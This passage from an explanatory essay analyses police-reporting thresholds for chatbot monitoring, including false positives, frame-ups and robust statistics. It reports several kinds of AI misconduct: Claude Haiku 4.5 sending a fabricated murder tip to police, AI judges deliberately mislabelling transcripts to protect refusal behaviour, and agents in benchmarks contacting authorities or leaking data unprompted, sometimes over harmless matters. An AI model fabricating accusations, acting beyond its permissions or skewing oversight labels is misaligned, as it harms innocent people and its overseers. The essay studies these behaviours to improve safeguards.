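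News coverage also pushes companies to lower their thresholds. The press can name the victims of a missed attack and cover the funerals and lawsuits, whereas an innocent person whom the police visited by mistake will often prefer that nobody hears about it. A company that adjusts its threshold after each scandal will therefore tend to keep lowering it until an innocent person dies during a police visit and the pressure reverses.

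OpenAI may still have been wrong in June 2025. Several of its staff reportedly wanted to call the police after reading the conversations, and their judgement is better evidence than hindsight. A good review would collect every account on which staff and managers disagreed that year, have outside experts judge them without knowing the outcomes, and see how often the managers were right not to report.

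### Reports by the model itself

In all of these cases, people at the company made the report. A chatbot that can send email or fill in web forms could also contact the police itself. A rule that it must never do so on its own initiative puts it at the bottom-left corner of the ROC curve, where it accuses nobody falsely but also reports no real plans.

Forbidding the model to report to the police is a better operating point than it sounds, because it closes only one route to them. The model can still refuse, urge the user to seek help or pass the conversation to a human reviewer, all of which should have much lower thresholds than reporting. The company's recall then comes from its monitoring and staff. The ban reduces recall only when nobody at the company would see the conversation or a reviewer would be too slow.

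Letting a model report to the police without human review looks dangerous at scale. In the earlier example of 100 million conversations a day, the 1,000 or so daily false flags would all become police reports. Cutting that to one a day would require a false positive rate of one in 100 million, and certifying that rate would take about 300 million confirmed innocent conversations. Every copy of the model would also make the same mistakes, so a model that can't recognise satire would report satirists everywhere, whereas a human reviewer with that weakness affects only one queue.

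In a small, accidental case of an AI reporting to the police, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder on July 18, 2026. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and it reached a Philadelphia police page about the murder. The model wrote that it remembered "seeing someone matching the description in the area", according to *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026), but the website contained no description of the killer. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

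The model was only completing a form, not reporting a suspicion, so this was not a false positive in the usual sense. But Anthropic applied no threshold or human review before the tip went out, so the only remaining safeguards were the police's spam filter, which caught it, and the vetting step behind that filter. Anthropic discovered the incident on September 28, more than two months later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). A false tip that named a real person could have done a lot of harm in that time.

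Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the test instructions told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. A written rule against contacting outsiders can have similar gaps, and a model may also fail to follow it. Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access in its internal tests until it had confirmed that its monitoring works. For a public chatbot, the equivalent would be software that blocks messages to the police unless a person approves them.

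## Do the guarantees hold when behaviour changes or evidence is planted?

Every cap on false positives and every calibration curve depends on future innocent people behaving like the innocent people whose conversations the company used to set the threshold. The cap still holds if harm only becomes rarer or more common. It can fail if innocent people start to behave differently, or if somebody fabricates evidence against them. A stricter threshold gives some protection against fabricated evidence, but it can miss most real harms.

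### What each change breaks

| What changes | False positive rate | Precision | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the base rate | stays the same | changes | breaks |
| Ordinary innocent behaviour | can exceed the cap | changes | breaks |
| Somebody fabricates evidence | can exceed the cap | falls | breaks, with high scores too high |

Suppose real plans fall from ten in a million conversations to one. The precision of the sharp detector from the first example drops from 47% to about 8%, and calibrated scores are too high until the company applies the base-rate correction. The cap and the guarantee from Rava and Gang still hold, but the base rate rarely changes alone. For example, a widely reported attack may inspire copycats, and it also gets millions of innocent people talking about it.

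A change in innocent behaviour can push the false-flag rate above the cap even if the detector treats each kind of conversation as before. Suppose 0.1% of innocent conversations are crime fiction and the detector flags 0.5% of those. That produces five false flags per million innocent conversations, and all other conversations add another five, for a total rate of 0.001%. Then a hit television series prompts people to write their own episodes, and crime fiction grows to 1% of innocent conversations. False flags rise to about 55 per million, more than five times the cap.

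A language model used as a detector can also change its verdict on the same conversation depending on what it is told about how the label will be used. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which a model had refused an operator's instruction, so "non-compliant" was always the correct label. When they told Claude Mythos Preview that this label would help train such refusals away, it gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. When they told it that the "compliant" label would have that effect, it was wrong in 16.7% of calls. Claude Opus 4.8 was wrong in 74.4% and 3.3% of calls, respectively.

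The researchers had picked transcripts about subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, and four models from other companies mislabelled between 1% and 14% of them under the first instruction. Still, a model that has been told its flags lead to police visits may flag differently than it does in a test that looks harmless. A company should measure the false positive rate with the exact prompt it will use in service, including any text about consequences.

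### Frame-ups at four times the cap

Let the false positive rate among ordinary innocent cases be 0.001%, exactly at the cap. In one innocent case in 10,000, somebody has framed the user by writing incriminating messages in the user's name, and 30% of these frame-ups score above the threshold. Then

overall false positive rate = 0.9999 × 0.001% + 0.0001 × 30% ≈ 0.004%

which is four times the cap. In a million innocent conversations there are ten ordinary false flags and 100 frame-ups, 30 of which succeed. Three quarters of the falsely accused are therefore victims of a frame-up. The sharp detector's precision falls from 47% to 18%. If frame-ups succeed this often, one in every 30,000 innocent cases would use up the whole cap, even with a detector that never made an ordinary mistake.

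The company might not notice, because its reviewers read the same fabricated messages as the detector and will probably label the successful frame-ups as real plans. If they do, the measured false positive rate stays at 0.001% and measured precision rises to about 80%, because they count 39 of the 49 flags as correct.

Conversations from before a chatbot company started calling the police don't help much either. They will contain too few frame-ups, because people have more reason to frame somebody once they know the company makes these calls. An AI agent can also fabricate evidence without a grudge, as Claude did with the murder tip in Philadelphia.

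### A cap for the worst-off group

An overall rate of 0.004% combines two different risks: 0.001% for an ordinary innocent user and 30% for a framed one. A company should measure separately, for ordinary innocent users, framed innocent users and real plans, how the share of cases flagged changes with the threshold. To do this, staff would have to construct a test set of frame-ups in test accounts.

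The cost in recall depends on how much the scores of framed users and real planners overlap. Here is what happens if the scores in all three groups follow bell curves with the same spread:

| Threshold | Ordinary innocents flagged per million | Frame-ups flagged, out of 100 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 10 | 30 | 90% |
| Raised until the overall rate is back to about 0.001% | fewer than 1 | 10 | 70% |
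| Raised until only 1% of frame-ups succeed | almost none | 1 | 30% |

Bringing the overall rate back to the cap lowers recall by 20 points, and a framed person still has a one in ten chance of being accused. Limiting that chance to 1% means missing seven in ten real plans.

Capping the rate in every group also caps the overall rate, whatever the mix of groups, because the overall rate is an average of the group rates weighted by group size. The hit television series would not push the overall rate above the cap if the detector also flagged at most 0.001% of crime fiction.

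But at that cap, the company needs about 300,000 innocent cases for each group. A 1% cap is more realistic for frame-ups, and to certify it the company must construct 299 frame-ups, none of which may pass the threshold. Even then, the result applies only to frame-ups like the ones staff thought of.

#### Huber's worst case

Statisticians have a way to plan for frame-ups that nobody has thought of. In 1965, Peter Huber assumed that a small share ε of the data could follow any distribution whatsoever. *Contamination* is the usual name for this, and *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives the formal definition. For innocent cases, it amounts to

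innocent cases = (1 − ε) × ordinary innocents + ε × anything at all

Huber then worked out the contamination that makes the two classes hardest to tell apart, known as the least favourable case. The best test against it is the ordinary likelihood-ratio test with the ratios clipped to a fixed maximum and minimum.

We can calculate the maximum for the earlier example with four kinds of conversation. Suppose that one innocent case in 10,000 is a frame-up (ε = 0.0001) and that the frame-ups imitate real plans as well as possible:

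| Kind of conversation | Share of real plans | Ordinary innocents per million | Frame-ups per million, worst case | Likelihood ratio without frame-ups | Likelihood ratio with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a target and a date | 30% | 4 | 44 | 75,000 | 6,250 |
| Mentions a weapon and a grievance | 20% | 6 | 26 | 33,333 | 6,250 |
| Praises a past attacker | 25% | 10 | 30 | 25,000 | 6,250 |
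| Anything else | 25% | about 999,900 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Naming a target and a date is now no stronger evidence than praising an attacker. At a base rate of one in 100,000, a conversation of any of these three kinds has only about a 6% chance of containing a real plan. These kinds include 120 innocent conversations per million, but a cap of 0.001% allows the company to flag only ten. It can do no better than flag one in 12 of these conversations at random, which cuts recall from 50% to about 6%, too low for the system to be worth running. If frame-ups could be this good, the company shouldn't accuse anyone based on the text of a conversation alone.

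This calculation doesn't require anyone to weigh the two errors against each other, because the least favourable case depends only on which distributions are possible, as the survey *Minimax Robust Detection* (2021) explains. It does require a value for ε. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) points out that nobody can estimate ε from the data when the contamination could be anything, and proposes a test that doesn't need it. A company using Huber's method would have to choose ε as a matter of policy, and the choice has a large effect on recall. If one in 100,000 innocent cases were a frame-up, instead of one in 10,000, recall in this example would be 25%.

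#### Clipping across several messages

Clipping is more practical when a detector multiplies likelihood ratios from many messages. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) notes that a single ratio near zero or infinity can ruin the product. If the detector clips each ratio at 100, one planted message can raise the odds of harm from one in 100,000 to at most about one in 1,000, and reaching even odds takes at least three incriminating messages. The system will miss a real planner who reveals the plan only once, because the odds for that person also stay at about one in 1,000.

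The same paper adds a rule that keeps the false positive rate below a chosen level however often the monitor checks, which suits a system that updates its score after every message. According to *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026), robust tests can stay valid even when the contamination adapts to earlier data. The tests still assume a limit on how much of the data is contaminated, and someone who can plant one message in an account can usually plant several more, which could exceed that limit.

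### Corroboration from an independent source

Requiring evidence from a source that the framer doesn't control can protect framed users with less loss of recall than a much higher threshold. Suppose the company keeps the original threshold but reports a user only if an outside source supports the suspicion, which happens for 60% of flagged plans and 5% of false flags. These rates are invented. In a million conversations with ten real plans, the company then reports 5.4 plans and two innocent people. Precision rises from 18% to 73%, and recall falls from 90% to 54%. A framed user's chance of being reported drops from 30% to 1.5%. Raising the threshold enough to reduce that chance to 1% left recall at only 30%.

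All of this depends on the source being independent. A second threat in the same account isn't independent, because whoever wrote the first could have written it too. Nor is a human reviewer who reads only the flagged messages, though they may catch ordinary mistakes. Login records would be better, as would a relative's description of the user's behaviour, provided the relative didn't plant the messages. Collecting such evidence intrudes on the user's privacy, so it should be limited to the few cases that are close to being reported to the police.

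*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) takes a similar position on AI systems that report wrongdoing by their own producers. It calls for a reporting channel, verification, and protection against false reports and gaming.

### Monitoring and scheduled resets

A company can tell that something has changed by watching the number of flags. The sharp detector flags about 19 conversations per million without frame-ups and about 49 with them. At a million conversations a day, that jump would stand out within a day, since chance alone rarely moves the count by more than about nine. But a wave of real plans or a new television series could produce the same jump. Reviewers therefore need to find out who the extra people are before the company raises the threshold, or it might do so just when real attacks are becoming more common.

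A company should also reset the threshold on a fixed schedule by running the order-statistic algorithm on fresh innocent conversations. Fixing the dates in advance makes it harder to move the threshold in response to a single scandal.

Each reset has its own risk of breaking the cap. If that risk is 5% and the company resets every three months, the chance of breaking the cap at least once in five years is about 64%. To keep the five-year risk to 5%, the company needs about 600,000 verified innocents for each reset instead of 300,000.

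Reusing old data would take less work, and researchers have studied how to do this when both classes have shifted. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (2025) bounds the gap between measured and true error by a margin that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases. For a million cases, one over the square root is 0.1%, which is a hundred times a cap of 0.001% even before the bound's constants are included. Such guarantees are useful for caps of a few per cent but far too loose for a cap on police reports.

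### Do AI agents report innocent people?

An AI agent that can send email could act on planted evidence without the company having set any threshold for doing so. Several groups have tested whether agents report apparent wrongdoing to outsiders. Most of these tests include neither cases in which nobody did anything wrong, which are needed to calculate a false positive rate, nor cases in which somebody forged the evidence, which are needed to learn about frame-ups.

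SnitchBench, built by the developer Theo Browne in 2025, gives models company documents that clearly describe crimes, along with tools for writing logs and sending email. Willison (2025) reports in *How often do LLMs snitch?* that models instructed to act boldly in service of their values contacted the government in 77.8% of runs and the media in 18.9%. Four models contacted the government every time, and o4-mini did so in just over a quarter of runs. Willison attributes the behaviour mostly to the instruction to act boldly. Because the company in the documents is always guilty, the 77.8% figure is a kind of recall.

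In October 2025, Anthropic ran a more informative test with Petri, its tool for automated audits. The target model did a routine task, such as summarising documents, as an agent in a fictional organisation whose files had evidence of wrongdoing deep inside them. A judge model scored whistleblowing from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest average of seven models, about 0.8, and GPT-5 had the lowest, about 0.25.

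The researchers then removed one feature of the scenario at a time. Removing the agent's freedom to act generally lowered the scores most, and brought GPT-5's score below 0.05. Removing the wrongdoing had a smaller effect, so the reports seem to have depended more on what the instructions allowed than on whether anybody had done anything wrong. Models sometimes tried to report a company for putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. We can't calculate a false positive rate from these innocent cases because Anthropic gives their average scores, not the share of runs that ended in a report.

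Newer models report to outsiders less often, at least in one scenario. Lynch and colleagues gave 13 models evidence that their own AI company was publishing a misleading safety result. The models sent confidential information outside the company in nine of 260 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in three of its 20 runs, and six models never did. With only 20 runs per model, a model that never did so could have a true rate of up to 14%. The count also leaves out cases where a model helped an employee make the disclosure, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in one run. The concern was always legitimate, so the test doesn't measure how models behave when the company is innocent.

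*When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (Guey, Jahangir and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the right design, although it measured whether agents told their own user rather than an outsider. The agents looked up records on a simulated message board where the researchers had planted notes addressed to another AI. Some notes asked for something harmful, such as secretly cancelling a booking, and matched notes asked for something harmless. Without any instruction to report, agents mentioned the readable harmful notes in 36 of 128 sessions and the readable harmless ones in three of 128. This gives an operating point of 28% recall and a 2.3% false positive rate, although telling a user about a harmless note doesn't accuse anyone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounted for 29 of the 36 mentions of harmful notes, so the average recall doesn't describe any single model well.

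| Test | Guilty cases | Innocent cases | Forged evidence against an innocent person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnitchBench | government contacted in 77.8% of runs | none | none |
| Petri, 2025 | average scores from about 0.25 to 0.8 | yes, but no reporting rate | none |
| Lynch and colleagues | external disclosure in 9 of 260 runs | none | none |
| Guey and colleagues | user told in 36 of 128 sessions | user told in 3 of 128 | none |

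*AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) also includes harmless scenarios, and most models reported none of them while a few reported fewer than 10%.

None of these tests combines an innocent person with a forged document. *EnvTrustBench*, a benchmark on a different subject, suggests that forgeries could work well. It checks whether agents act on evidence in their surroundings that conflicts with the facts. Three agent systems built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro were each run 275 times, and they followed the false evidence in 91% to 97% of runs. Those tasks didn't involve accusing anyone. An agent might be more careful before writing to the police, but that isn't a safe assumption without a test.

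The rates also depend heavily on how researchers write the scenarios. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) made its audits more realistic, partly by placing the tempting evidence later and among mundane material. Several models then took less unprompted initiative, apparently because some of them missed or ignored the evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes about 4,100 audit sessions and warns that the scenarios do not match the distribution of real use, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing models.

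Even if all 4,100 sessions had involved innocent people and the model had reported none of them, that would show only that its false positive rate in such scenarios was probably below 0.07%, which is about 70 times the 0.001% cap.
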